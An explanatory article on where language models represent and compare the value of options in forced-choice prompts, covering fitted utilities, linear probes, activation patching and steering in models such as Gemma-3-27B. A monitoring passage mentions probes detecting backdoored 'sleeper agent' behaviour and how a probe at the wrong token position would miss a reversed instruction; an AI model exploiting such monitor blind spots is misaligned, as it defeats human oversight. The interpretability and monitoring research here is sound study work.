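# Where a language model values and compares options: locating a choice by layer and token position

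## The question, and how a forced choice passes through a language model

A forced choice is a prompt that offers a language model two options and requires it to pick one. Researchers use such prompts to measure a model's preferences, and the answers of large models are consistent enough to rank hundreds of options from best to worst. To answer, the model has to represent something about each option, compare the two, and turn the result into the letter it outputs. A language model processes each word of the prompt through a stack of layers, so we can ask at which layer and at which words each of these steps happens.

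Here is a small example of such a prompt:

> Which of these two tasks would you rather do?
> Option A: Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper.
> Option B: Prove that the square root of 2 is irrational.
> Answer with only "A" or "B".

The layout follows the template in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), where the options are states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues instead offered models pairs of tasks and had them carry out the one they picked.

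### From the first option to the answer

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. When the network processes the words about the lighthouse keeper, which are the story's option tokens, it can use the question above them but nothing below, so its computations there would be the same whatever option B was. The network may already register at these tokens that the story is attractive, but it can compare the story with the proof only at later tokens.

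The option tokens of the proof, by contrast, come after all of option A. By the word "irrational", the network has all the information it needs to compare the two options, but whether it does so there is an open question.

The instruction to answer with a letter comes next, followed by the turn boundary, which consists of the special tokens that a chat format inserts between the user's message and the reply. In the format of Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, Gilg and colleagues read activations at three of these tokens: an end-of-turn token that closes the user's message, a token that names the assistant's role, and a newline. These tokens carry no content, but the model can draw on the entire prompt when it processes them. The newline is also the answer position here, because the model must reply at once and the next token will be "A" or "B". If a model writes a few words before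 it names its choice, the answer position comes later.

The story is in the first slot and the proof is in the second. An order swap is a second prompt with the same two tasks in exchanged slots. A model that prefers the story should answer "A" to the first prompt and "B" to the second.

### Layers, the residual stream and attention

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. This vector is the residual stream. In Gemma-3-27B it has 5,376 entries, and 62 layers read it and add to it in turn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

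$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after that layer. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector in isolation. Attention is the part that carries information from one token to another. An attention head working at position $t$ computes a query vector $q_t$, matches it against a key vector $k_{t'}$ at each position $t'$ it can read, and converts the matches into weights that sum to one:

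$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The head can draw on position $t$ and every position before it, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. It mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the stream at $t$. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the answer position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In the example, the scores of "A" and "B" determine the choice.

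With this wiring, any comparison of the story with the proof needs at least one attention step that brings information about both to the same token, and that token cannot come earlier than option B. At layer 30, a later token reads what layer 29 left at the option tokens, so nothing that layers 30 and above write there can reach it at that step. What the last layer writes at the word "keeper" reaches no other token. Attention must therefore copy information about an option to other tokens while there are still layers above to use it, though the information may also remain fully readable at the option's own tokens.

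### Fitting a utility to the choices

Finding where a network represents value first requires a measure of value based on the model's answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, sampling each pair 20 times, ten in each order. The share of answers favouring one outcome estimates the probability that the model chooses it over the other. They queried 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, focusing on pairs with similar fitted values and on outcomes they had rarely compared so far.

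They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which has its origin in psychology. It treats the utility of an option as a random draw from a bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and supposes that the option with the higher draw wins. For options $x$ and $y$ this gives

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Suppose the story has a mean of 0.8 and the proof a mean of 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. The denominator is then 1, the fraction is 0.6, and $\Phi(0.6)$ is about 0.73, so the model should pick the story in 14 or 15 of 20 samples. With a gap of 2 instead of 0.6 it would pick the story about 98% of the time. Adding the same amount to both means changes nothing. A utility in this sense, the fitted mean of an option, therefore has no natural zero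 and says only how the option fares against others.

The fit is informative because it can fail. Utilities fitted to random choices predict the choice in 50.3% of held-out pairs, while those fitted to the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted 92.0%. Preference cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, fell below 1% in the largest models.

Averaging over the two orders hides any effect of the order itself. Offered 3,000 dollars or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was 10,000 dollars, and the car in both orders when it was 1,000 dollars. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as an expression of indifference, and show that averaging over orders improves the fit across many models. But a fixed bias toward the first slot, if strong enough to outweigh a small difference in utility,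 would produce the same pattern and the same improvement. Under either explanation, the answer to a single prompt depends on slot as well as value, so an experiment on the model's internals has to separate the two effects.

### Reading a value and using it

A linear probe is the usual instrument for finding a quantity such as utility in the residual stream. It is a regression from activations to the quantity,

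$$\hat{\mu} = w^\top x + b$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, and training fixes the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The weights define a value direction: the further an activation lies along $w$, the higher the predicted utility. Mazeika and colleagues found that such probes did little better than chance in a small Llama model with a billion parameters and came close to the fitted utilities themselves as model size grew. Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities to a pool of 6,000 tasks, trained the probe on 4,000 of them and kept 1,000 for testing. Predicted and fitted utilities correlated at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model from Alibaba.

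Those figures are high, but they come from prompts that each contained one task and no choice. They show that after a network reads a task on its own, it carries information at the end of the message that predicts how the task would fare against another, but not that the same information is present at the option tokens when two tasks appear together, or that any later computation uses it. Barez and colleagues list several ways a probe can succeed on a quantity the model does not use. The probe may detect a correlate, such as mathematics if mathematics problems happen to be popular, or the information may be left over from earlier processing and never used again. Belinkov (2021) had already reviewed such shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers*, when the method was mostly used to study grammar.

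The worry has experimental support. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* trained networks on a task to which one property of the input was irrelevant, mere noise, and the 2020 paper found that probes still recovered the property well above chance. In small transformers trained on sequences of brackets, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) could read off three quantities, among them the depth of nesting and the bracket on top of the stack, meaning the latest one still open. Erasing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, whereas blocking attention to the top of the stack destroyed it. (Erasing a direction and blocking attention are different operations, so the contrast is a little less clean than it sounds.)

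Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to preferences in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They split the activations read by a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B into thousands of separate features. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's output reversed 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. On held-out statements, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. A probe's weights are therefore only weak evidence of which features the model uses.

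*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines position and layer directly in image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens that cover the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations had no effect. In the middle layers, the replacement flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. The first result is expected given the deadline described above. The second means that searching for value with probes can miss places that affect the choice. Finding those places requires an intervention, either activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another, or steering, which adds a chosen vector to the residual stream.

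### Three accounts of where the choice happens

Gilg and colleagues start from a candidate account in which models, when they consider options, "represent how much they like them, much as humans do." The value-first account specifies where this happens. The network computes the value of the story at the story's tokens and the value of the proof at the proof's tokens, and a later token collects the two values and compares them. If so, raising the value signal at either option's tokens should make the model more likely to choose that option, even though its description is unchanged. The signal at the first option should also affect the choice without any contribution from the second option, because the model computes it before processing the second.

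On the compare-on-reading account, the model compares the options while processing the second one. As it processes the proof, it attends to the story, and the state at the proof's tokens already encodes whether the proof is better or worse than the story. The account predicts an asymmetry between the options, in that the state at the second option's tokens should depend on the first option. Copying that state from a prompt with a different first option should therefore change the choice, even though the second option's text is identical. Blocking attention from the second option to the first should also disrupt the choice.

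On the late-evaluation account, the option tokens hold mainly descriptions (a short story, a lighthouse, a proof about a square root), and the network evaluates little until the turn boundary or the answer position, where the whole request is available. If so, changing the value signal at the option tokens should have a weak effect on the choice, and replacing the state at the turn boundary should have a strong effect.

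These accounts are harder to tell apart than the list of predictions suggests. On all three, replacing all the activations at the story's tokens with those from another task will change the answer, because it changes which task is on offer. An informative test has to change an option's value without changing which task it is, or change the comparison without changing either option. More than one account could also be true. A network could form a rough value at each option and revise it at the turn boundary, and the mixture could vary with the model or the wording of the prompt. If the question came after the two tasks instead of before them, the network would process both without any information that a choice was coming.

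### What depends on the answer

This matters for monitoring, where a probe runs alongside a model and flags, say, a strong pull toward a harmful option. Such a probe can work even if the signal it reads doesn't cause the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe simple linear probes that detected the triggered behaviour of "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful policy that a particular cue sets off, with a detection score (AUROC) above 99%, where 50% is chance. But a probe can only detect information that has reached its token position. Adding the sentence "Pick the one you like less" to the end of the example prompt reverses the right answer but leaves the activations at both options unchanged. A monitor at the option tokens would therefore miss the reversal, while one at the answer position could in principle catch it, with less time left to act.

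The location matters more for someone who wants to change a choice. An edit at the option tokens has no effect once later tokens have stopped attending to them, and if the late-evaluation account is right, an edit to value there would have little effect at any layer. Even an edit at the correct location may not control the choice. Barez and colleagues point out that other components may compensate for the one an edit disables, and that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another.

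Finally, whether a model values options first or only compares them affects how to interpret its fitted utilities. They might predict choices without causing them, as a chess rating predicts wins by summarising past games. On the value-first account, something in the network corresponds to the story's utility and affects the choice. If the network only compares, the story's utility is a summary of many comparisons. A 92% fit is compatible with both accounts. Evidence from outside forced choices is mixed. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities that predicted more than 85% of held-out choices in all 28 combinations of model and subject area, then told the models that a sponsor would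 fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. It reports that outcomes the models reliably chose did not reliably work as incentives. This would happen if utility were only a pattern in answers to forced choices, but also if a real value signal drove those answers and played no part when the model was writing an essay.

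## How activation patching locates a choice

Activation patching saves part of the network's state while the model processes one prompt and inserts it while the model processes another. If the answer to the second prompt changes, the inserted state contained something that the rest of the network uses. Researchers have used versions of this method, also called causal tracing and interchange intervention, since about 2020. For a while, each group chose its own prompts and measures. Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that these choices can change the result, and studies from 2026 still follow much of the paper's advice.

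### The procedure

Suppose we want to know where a model settles on the lighthouse story instead of the proof.

1. Write two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers, for example one with the story first and one with the proof first. Call one the donor and the other the recipient.
2. Run the model on the donor and save the residual stream at every layer and token. Run it on the recipient too and record the answer, which serves as the baseline.
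3. Run the recipient again, but at one layer $\ell$ and one token position $t$ overwrite the vector: $h^{\text{recipient}}_{\ell,t} \leftarrow h^{\text{donor}}_{\ell,t}$. Let the network compute the rest as usual.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from the baseline towards the donor's answer.
5. Repeat for the other layers and positions, and then for many more pairs of prompts.

The result is a grid with one cell for each combination of layer and token. For a 60-token prompt and the 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B, filling the grid takes 3,720 patched runs per pair.

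After the patch, the layers above $\ell$ at position $t$ start from the donor's vector. Later tokens can attend to both this vector and the recipient's unpatched tokens. A patched run therefore mixes two prompts, which is much of the reason it is hard to interpret.

An older variant used no second prompt and instead added random noise to the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the words with others of equal length ("The Eiffel Tower is in" against "The Colosseum is in"). In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as replacement did. They suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism being studied. In a smaller GPT-2, certain attention heads complete "John gave a book to" with the right name, and they normally put 0.58 of their attention on that name. With noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names in the prompt.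 Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where possible. It suits a forced choice well, since any two options make a natural prompt.

### Measuring the effect of a patch

The score that the network gives a token at the end is called its logit, and the usual measure for a forced choice is the difference between the logits of the two letters:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{A}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{B})$$

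A positive value favours "A". The size gives the odds, so at +3 the model is $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely to answer "A" as "B". Recovery is the fraction of the gap between recipient and donor that the patch closes:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{donor}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{recipient}}}$$

Suppose the donor is at +3 and answers "A", while the recipient is at −2 and answers "B". The gap is 5. If a patch moves the recipient to +1, it has covered 3 of the 5 units, so recovery is 0.6, and the answer flips because the sign has changed. If another patch moves it only to −0.5, recovery is 0.3 and the answer stays "B". The flip rate counts only the first patch, even though the second covered 30% of the gap.

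With these numbers, the answer flips once recovery passes 0.4. When patching from the "B" prompt into the "A" prompt, the score starts at +3, so recovery must pass 0.6. If the recipient had preferred "B" only slightly, at −0.2, a recovery of 0.07 would have been enough. Flip rates therefore partly reflect how strongly the model preferred its original answer, and two studies with different option pairs can report different flip rates for the same mechanism. Recovery can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. A negative value means the patch moved the score away from the donor's, as *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains.

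Flip rates need their own baseline when the experimenter samples answers instead of taking the most likely one. For example, a model that picks the story in 73% of samples will give different answers in two unpatched runs about 39% of the time.

One reason to measure the logit difference between the two letters, rather than the probability of "A", is that a patch may raise both logits at once, for instance by making the model more inclined to answer with a letter at all. Taking the difference cancels this out. The choice of measure can also change where an effect appears to be. When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 XL on facts about named subjects, the last token of the subject had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens by probability but only 1.22 times by logit difference, so probability alone would have made the effect look much more concentrated at the last token.

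The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the network tends to push it towards zero. In the example above, damage that moved the recipient from −2 to 0 would count as a recovery of 0.4, even though no information came from the donor.

### Patching in both directions

Most descriptions of the method call one prompt clean and the other corrupt. Denoising copies a state from the clean run into the corrupt run and tests whether that state is enough to restore the clean answer. Noising copies a state from the corrupt run into the clean run and tests whether the clean answer depends on the overwritten state. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that such choices of method can yield different circuits from the same model and task. In a forced choice, both prompts are ordinary requests, so the clean and corrupt labels are only a convention.

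The two directions of patching can give different results when several states contribute to an answer. Suppose the network outputs "A" only if the states at the end-of-turn token and the newline both support it. Copying one of these states into a run that answered "B" changes nothing, because the other state still supports "B". Copying a single "B" state into a run that answered "A" flips the answer. If either state is enough for "A", one copied "A" state flips a "B" run, but one copied "B" state leaves an "A" run unchanged because the other state still supports "A". *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes these cases as logic gates: noising recovers a complete AND gate but misses part of an OR gate, and denoising does the opposite.

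In a choice between two letters, "A needs both" means the same as "B needs only one", so patching in both directions covers both cases if the results for each direction are kept separate. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts* averages recovery over the two directions. This is reasonable when they agree, but an average of 0.5 could also come from full recovery in one direction and none in the other. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directions and found similar results.

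### Three ways to pair the prompts

Patching can only locate information that differs between the donor and recipient prompts. If both prompts offer the same two tasks, for example, no patch will show where the network represents which tasks are on offer. Three kinds of prompt pair are useful for studying choices. In each, the recipient is the earlier prompt with the story as option A and the proof as option B, and the model answers "A".

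An order swap changes only which task is in which slot, and therefore which letter each task gets. The tasks, the letters and the total length of the prompt stay the same.

Another way to build the donor prompt is to replace one option, for example by swapping the story for copying out a phone directory, while the proof keeps its text, slot and letter. The two prompts then differ in how attractive the first option is, but also in its topic, its difficulty and everything else that distinguishes a directory from a story. Unlike the order swap, this pair allows the test that the compare-on-reading account calls for, which is patching at the proof's unchanged tokens. However, a plain copy of the first option's description at those tokens might have the same effect as a finished comparison.

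The third kind of donor keeps both tasks in place and changes their labels. It might swap the letters, so that the story is still first but is labeled B, or use new labels. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, ran its prompts with the labels A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4.

A formalism from Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, makes it easier to see what these pairs isolate. It describes a state as a sum of fillers bound to roles, where a filler is a piece of content and a role is a place in a structure. For our recipient, with $f$ for the tasks and $r$ for the slots,

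$$h = f_{\text{story}} \otimes r_1 + f_{\text{proof}} \otimes r_2$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, so that each pairing of task and slot has its own pattern. Subtracting the recipient from an order-swapped donor gives

$$\Delta h_{\text{swap}} = (f_{\text{proof}} - f_{\text{story}}) \otimes (r_1 - r_2)$$

and subtracting it from a donor with the story replaced gives

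$$\Delta h_{\text{replace}} = (f_{\text{directory}} - f_{\text{story}}) \otimes r_1$$

The first expression leaves only the arrangement, whereas the second contains the whole difference between two tasks, of which value is at most one part. The formalism is an approximation. When Zhang and McCoy fitted it to the state at the full stop of simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", it explained over 60% of the variance in three language models. The formalism also describes only the available options, so the sum would need another term to represent the choice itself.

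### A slot signal and a task signal

Suppose we patch the turn boundary in an order swap and the answer changes. The copied state might encode "the second slot", "the story", or just "the letter B", and each possibility has different consequences.

Suppose a model prefers the story wherever it appears. The donor lists the story second, so the model answers "B". If the copied state encodes "the second slot", the recipient's answer flips to its own second option, the proof. If it encodes "the story", the answer stays the same, because the recipient would have picked the story anyway.

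A model that always picks the first option answers "A" both in the donor prompt, which lists the proof first, and in the recipient prompt, which lists it second. Patching leaves the recipient's answer unchanged if the copied activation encodes "first slot", but switches it to the second option if the activation encodes "the proof".

In both cases the slot signal and the task signal favour different options, because the task the donor chose is in the other slot in the recipient. So one signal matches the recipient's original answer and the other opposes it. The table gives the answer each signal predicts for these and the other kinds of pair.

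| Donor prompt | Donor's answer | If the state means "this slot" | If it means "this task" | If it means "this letter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order swap, model prefers the story (A: proof, B: story) | B, the story | B, flip | A, no flip | B, flip |
| Order swap, model always picks the first slot (A: proof, B: story) | A, the proof | A, no flip | B, flip | A, no flip |
| Story replaced by a dull task (A: directory, B: proof) | B, the proof | B, flip | B, flip | B, flip |
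| Letters exchanged (B: story, A: proof) | B, the story | A, no flip | A, no flip | B, flip |

Replacing an option is the most sensitive test of whether a position holds the choice in any form, because the slot, letter and task signals all work together. For the same reason, it cannot show which signal is present. An order swap separates slot from task, but separating slot from letter also requires changing the labels. Gilg and colleagues ran an order swap at the end-of-turn token of Gemma-3-27B and changed the labels in one condition. They write that the slot cue and the task cue "agree" when the recipient still contains the task the donor preferred. But the cues conflict in an order swap, so if the model had a stable preference, a task signal would have worked against the flips.

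The direction of patching also matters. If the third row is reversed, the donor offers the story and the proof, and the recipient offers the directory and the proof. The donor's state may now represent "the story", which is not one of the recipient's options. A slot signal would still flip the answer to the directory, the dull task, but a task signal would have no matching option to select.

With only two options, a single donor-recipient pair cannot give all three signals different predictions, but with a longer list it can. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tests models on lists of linked items, such as people and the foods they love, and asks about one of them. In one example, the recipient prompt lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. The donor prompt pairs them differently and asks about Ann, who is now second in the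 list and loves pie. After the donor's state at the last token is copied into the recipient, the answer "jam" indicates a position signal (second in the list), "ale" a signal for the name Ann, and "pie" a direct pointer to the donor's answer. "Tea" means that the patch did not change the answer.

In lists of 20, position determined the answer at the beginning and the end but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the other two signals had more influence. The two options in a forced choice are the first and last items in the list, so the slot signal should be strong for both if choosing resembles looking up a fact.

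What a position holds can also change from one layer to the next. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, gave models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". The recipient prompt has a number above 5, so the model answers "dog". One donor prompt has a number below 5 and a reversed rule, so its answer is also "dog". Copying this donor's state into the recipient should leave the answer unchanged if the state contains the answer word, but should change it to "cat" if the state contains the test result, "not greater than 5", because the recipient's own rule still applies. At the last token of Gemma-3-4B, this donor flipped at least 97% of answers in layers 20 to 22 and none at layer 23. Another donor, with the reversed rule but a number above 5, has the answer "cat". It flipped no answers in layers 20 to 22 and 99% at layer 23. The token therefore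 held the test result through layer 22 and the answer word at layer 23. An order swap that covers only one layer, or combines many, could miss such a change.

### How to read the grid

The results at the four corners of the grid follow from the architecture. Copying the donor's vectors at the earliest layer, at every token where the prompts differ, amounts to changing the text, so the model gives the donor's answer. In an order swap, this means patching the tokens of both options, because patching only the first would make the recipient prompt offer the proof twice. Patching the answer position in the last layer copies the output itself, so recovery is exactly 1. Patching the answer position at the earliest layer has no effect, because the token there is the same in both prompts. Patching the option tokens in the last layer also has no effect, because no later token uses those vectors.

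Activation patching is informative when it shows in which layers the option tokens lose their influence on the choice, which positions gain that influence, and whether it passes through other tokens on the way. Finding only that patching works at the option tokens in early layers and at the answer position in late layers reveals almost nothing about the model.

Abdelsalam and colleagues wrote 45 sets of short Python functions in which some versions contain a misleading name or comment, such as "odd" where the code tests for even numbers. They asked four models of seven or eight billion parameters to predict the output. Median recovery was about 1 both at the changed words, where it peaked around layer 2, and at the final token, where it peaked around layers 23 to 26. The method guarantees high recovery at both of these extremes. Around layers 10 and 11, however, patching a few tokens whose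 text was unchanged gave a median recovery of 0.52. Half of the runs had at most one of these carrier tokens. The 0.52 is somewhat inflated because the researchers counted only tokens with recovery above 0.3, but it shows that information about the conflict passes through particular places in the middle of the prompt.

Influence over a choice moves from one token to another in some models but not in others. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets and patched two tokens: the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme, and the newline after it. In Gemma-3-27B, the last word lost its influence around layer 30 while the newline gained it, and patching the newline at layer 33 produced the donor's rhyme in 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer, even though probes could predict the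 rhyme from it. These models continued to rely on the last word. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts per model, and the 63% has an interval from 48% to 78%, but the difference between models is far larger than that. Much of the evidence on preferences so far also comes from Gemma-3-27B, so it may not hold for other models.

An empty cell, where the patch had no effect, can have several causes. A patch at a late token in an early layer may fail because later layers read the recipient's original option tokens again and overwrite the donor's choice. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* found that patching layers before the 24th did not change the predicted answer of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model, and suggests that either those layers contribute nothing or layer 24 overrides them. A patch in a late layer may fail because earlier layers have already copied the signal to other tokens. A probe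 may still be able to decode the information at the original position, even though it has no further effect there. Distinguishing a position that affected the choice in earlier layers from one that never did requires checking those layers in the same column of the grid.

The shape of the whole patching grid can sometimes suggest which algorithm a model uses. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow a series of reshufflings and predicted the pattern each possible algorithm would produce. They patched the sequence from its start up to a given token. A model that followed one shuffle per layer would produce a diagonal boundary between patches that work and patches that don't. A model that combined neighbouring shuffles into ever larger groups would produce a curved boundary, with the stretch that needs patching roughly doubling at each layer.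 The trained models matched either this curve or the pattern for a variant of the grouping algorithm that first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. Li and colleagues stress that such a match is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses a given algorithm.

The same caution applies to the three accounts of choice. The network might value each option as it reads it, with later tokens collecting the values, or it might evaluate nothing until the turn boundary, with later tokens collecting the descriptions. In both cases, the option tokens should matter in early layers and lose their influence once later tokens have collected the information, so the two patching grids could look identical. Patching a whole residual vector moves the description together with any value it contains, so it can show at which layer the information moves but not whether that information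 includes values.

### Where patching goes wrong

The most mundane problem is that options can differ in length. If the story takes ten tokens and the proof fourteen, swapping them leaves the turn boundary where it was, but the tokens of the two options no longer match one to one. Researchers therefore often use only replacements of equal length. *Lost with a Map* (2026), which changes one detail that a user mentioned earlier in a dialogue, requires the new wording to have the same number of tokens as the old. Abdelsalam and colleagues had to meet this requirement for four models at once, each of which tokenizes text differently. The model must also answer at a predictable position. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses a version of Qwen3-4B that never writes out its reasoning first, so that every token keeps its position from run to run.

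That model also shows position bias, since its choices between options fell into three patterns that depended on the order. A biased model may answer "A" in both orders. The pair then belongs in the second row of the table instead of the first, and the predictions for slot and task signals are swapped. A flip rate that pools stable and biased pairs therefore mixes two different tests. Researchers can avoid this by running both orders without a patch and analysing the two groups separately.

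Biased pairs also produce tiny denominators, because the donor and recipient scores can be almost equal. If the recipient scores +1.00 and the donor +1.05, a patch that raises the score to +1.20 has a recovery of 4. Abdelsalam and colleagues discarded pairs with a gap below 0.10 logits and repeated the analysis with cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.25. Preferences may need a stricter cutoff, because even at a gap of 0.25, a random change of 0.1 looks like a recovery of 0.4.

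A patch can also destroy the answer format. Suppose it leaves the model 3% likely to output "A", 2% likely to output "B" and 95% likely to output something else. The logit difference now favors "A". Thavarasa and Sukumar count a flip only if the two answer words together keep a probability of at least 0.30. With this label-mass gate, inserting a random vector of the same length as a real one flipped about 2% of answers, and inserting a state from an unrelated item flipped about 4%.

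After a single-layer patch at the end-of-turn token, later layers can still attend to the recipient's options and restore the original choice. An all-layer patch holds the token in the donor's state throughout, so it is more powerful, but it doesn't show which layer mattered. It is useless at the answer position, because it includes the last layer and so copies the donor's output. A middle option is to patch a window of neighbouring layers. Zhang and Nanda did this with MLPs in GPT-2 XL and got peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects, so they advise starting with single layers.

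The opposite mistake is to patch too little. When Ma and Rui replaced the output of one, two or three attention heads at the newline token in Gemma, hardly any rhymes changed, but replacing the output of five heads changed 46% of them.

Controls are needed to show that an effect comes from the donor's content and not just from overwriting the recipient's state. The simplest is a self-patch, which copies the recipient's own state back into it. If this changes anything, there is a bug. *Lost with a Map* uses three others: a random vector of matched length, a state with unrelated content at the right place, and the right content at a neighbouring place. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) adds a control that uses randomly chosen attention heads at the same positions, and attributes an effect to its circuit only if the matched patch beats the controls.

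In *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026), patching from a clean run of the same puzzle recovered 61% of a Qwen model's answers on one set of 31 puzzles. Patching from a random source recovered 39%, and patching in a vector of zeros recovered 16%. With so few puzzles, the intervals for 61% and 39% overlap, so a large part of the apparent effect may have had little to do with using a clean run of the same puzzle.

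In a choice experiment, even an unrelated donor can affect the answer. A donor prompt about two entirely different tasks may still carry "the second slot", and a flip caused by that signal would be a real result rather than a flaw in the experiment. A stricter control uses an unrelated donor prompt on which the model chose the same slot and letter as it did on the recipient prompt, so that neither signal favors a different answer.

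Even a patch that passes these tests may create a state that never occurs in normal use, because the prompt contains the recipient's options but the conclusion after them comes from the donor. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, compares each patched activation with those seen in ordinary runs and flags any that lie too far from them. It treats a flagged activation's effect on the output as harmless if small and possibly spurious if larger. Patches can also have side effects. In *Lost with a Map*, replacing one detail reversed the model's preference between the old and the new value in every checkpoint, but it also disturbed the network's record of other details in the dialogue. Agreement with the unpatched run on those details fell to between 91% and 94%.

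*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) swaps stored image information between runs and treats its results as measures of sensitivity to that specific replacement, not of the share a pathway contributes to ordinary generation. Similarly, a recovery of 0.6 at the end-of-turn token would not mean that 60% of the choice is located there, because two tokens that each hold a full copy of the choice can both have a recovery near 1.

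## Does value at the option tokens affect the choice?

Steering along a value direction is more selective than patching a whole residual vector, because it raises the utility a probe would read at an option's tokens and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. When Gilg and colleagues did this in Gemma-3-27B, the model chose the steered option almost every time. So a value signal at the option tokens can change a choice. It is harder to establish whether it normally does, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't.

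### What the value direction tracks

The 6,000 tasks came from five collections: real requests to ChatGPT, short instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that set two values against each other. The probe read the end-of-turn token in Gemma. In Qwen-3.5-122B it read the newline just before the reply, where probes did slightly better. The correlations on new tasks were 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. They fell only to 0.83 and 0.87 when the tasks came from a topic missing from the training set. A probe that had learned only which topics are popular, such as mathematics, would not do this well on a new topic.

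The stronger evidence comes from changing the preference while keeping the task the same. Adding "you adore cheese" or its opposite to the prompt changed how often the models chose tasks about cheese, and the probe's scores for those tasks changed with the choices (a correlation of about 0.95). In another test, Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography for the model to adopt. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task that matched the changed sentence had the largest shift in score among the 50 tasks.

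They also gave Gemma an evil persona. By default the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones on the same topic, but under the evil persona it scored them 1.15 points above. For comparison, they fitted a probe to a text encoder, a separate model that represents what a text means, and that probe's scores did not change sign. On Qwen the gap narrowed under the evil persona but did not reverse.

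The direction may represent something broader than liking a task, so "approval" might be a better word for it than "preference". In Gemma, the probe's average scores for true and false statements differ by 1.9 standard deviations, though the probe was not trained to tell them apart.

### Steering one task against the other

For a choice between two tasks, Gilg and colleagues added the direction at every token of one task and subtracted it at every token of the other:

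$$h_t \leftarrow h_t \pm c\,\bar{n}\,\hat{w}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the value direction scaled to length 1, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the residual vectors at that layer, and $c$ sets the strength of the push. At $c = 0.06$, the push is 6% of that average length.

At layer 23, the chance that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 at $c = -0.06$ to about 0.99 at $c = +0.06$. The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other harmless. A random direction of the same length had no effect. The test used 150 pairs, each in both orders, after a smaller set of 50 pairs had been used to pick the layer. Gilg and colleagues chose 0.06 as the end of the range after looking at the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but this hardly matters because the effect covers nearly the whole probability scale.

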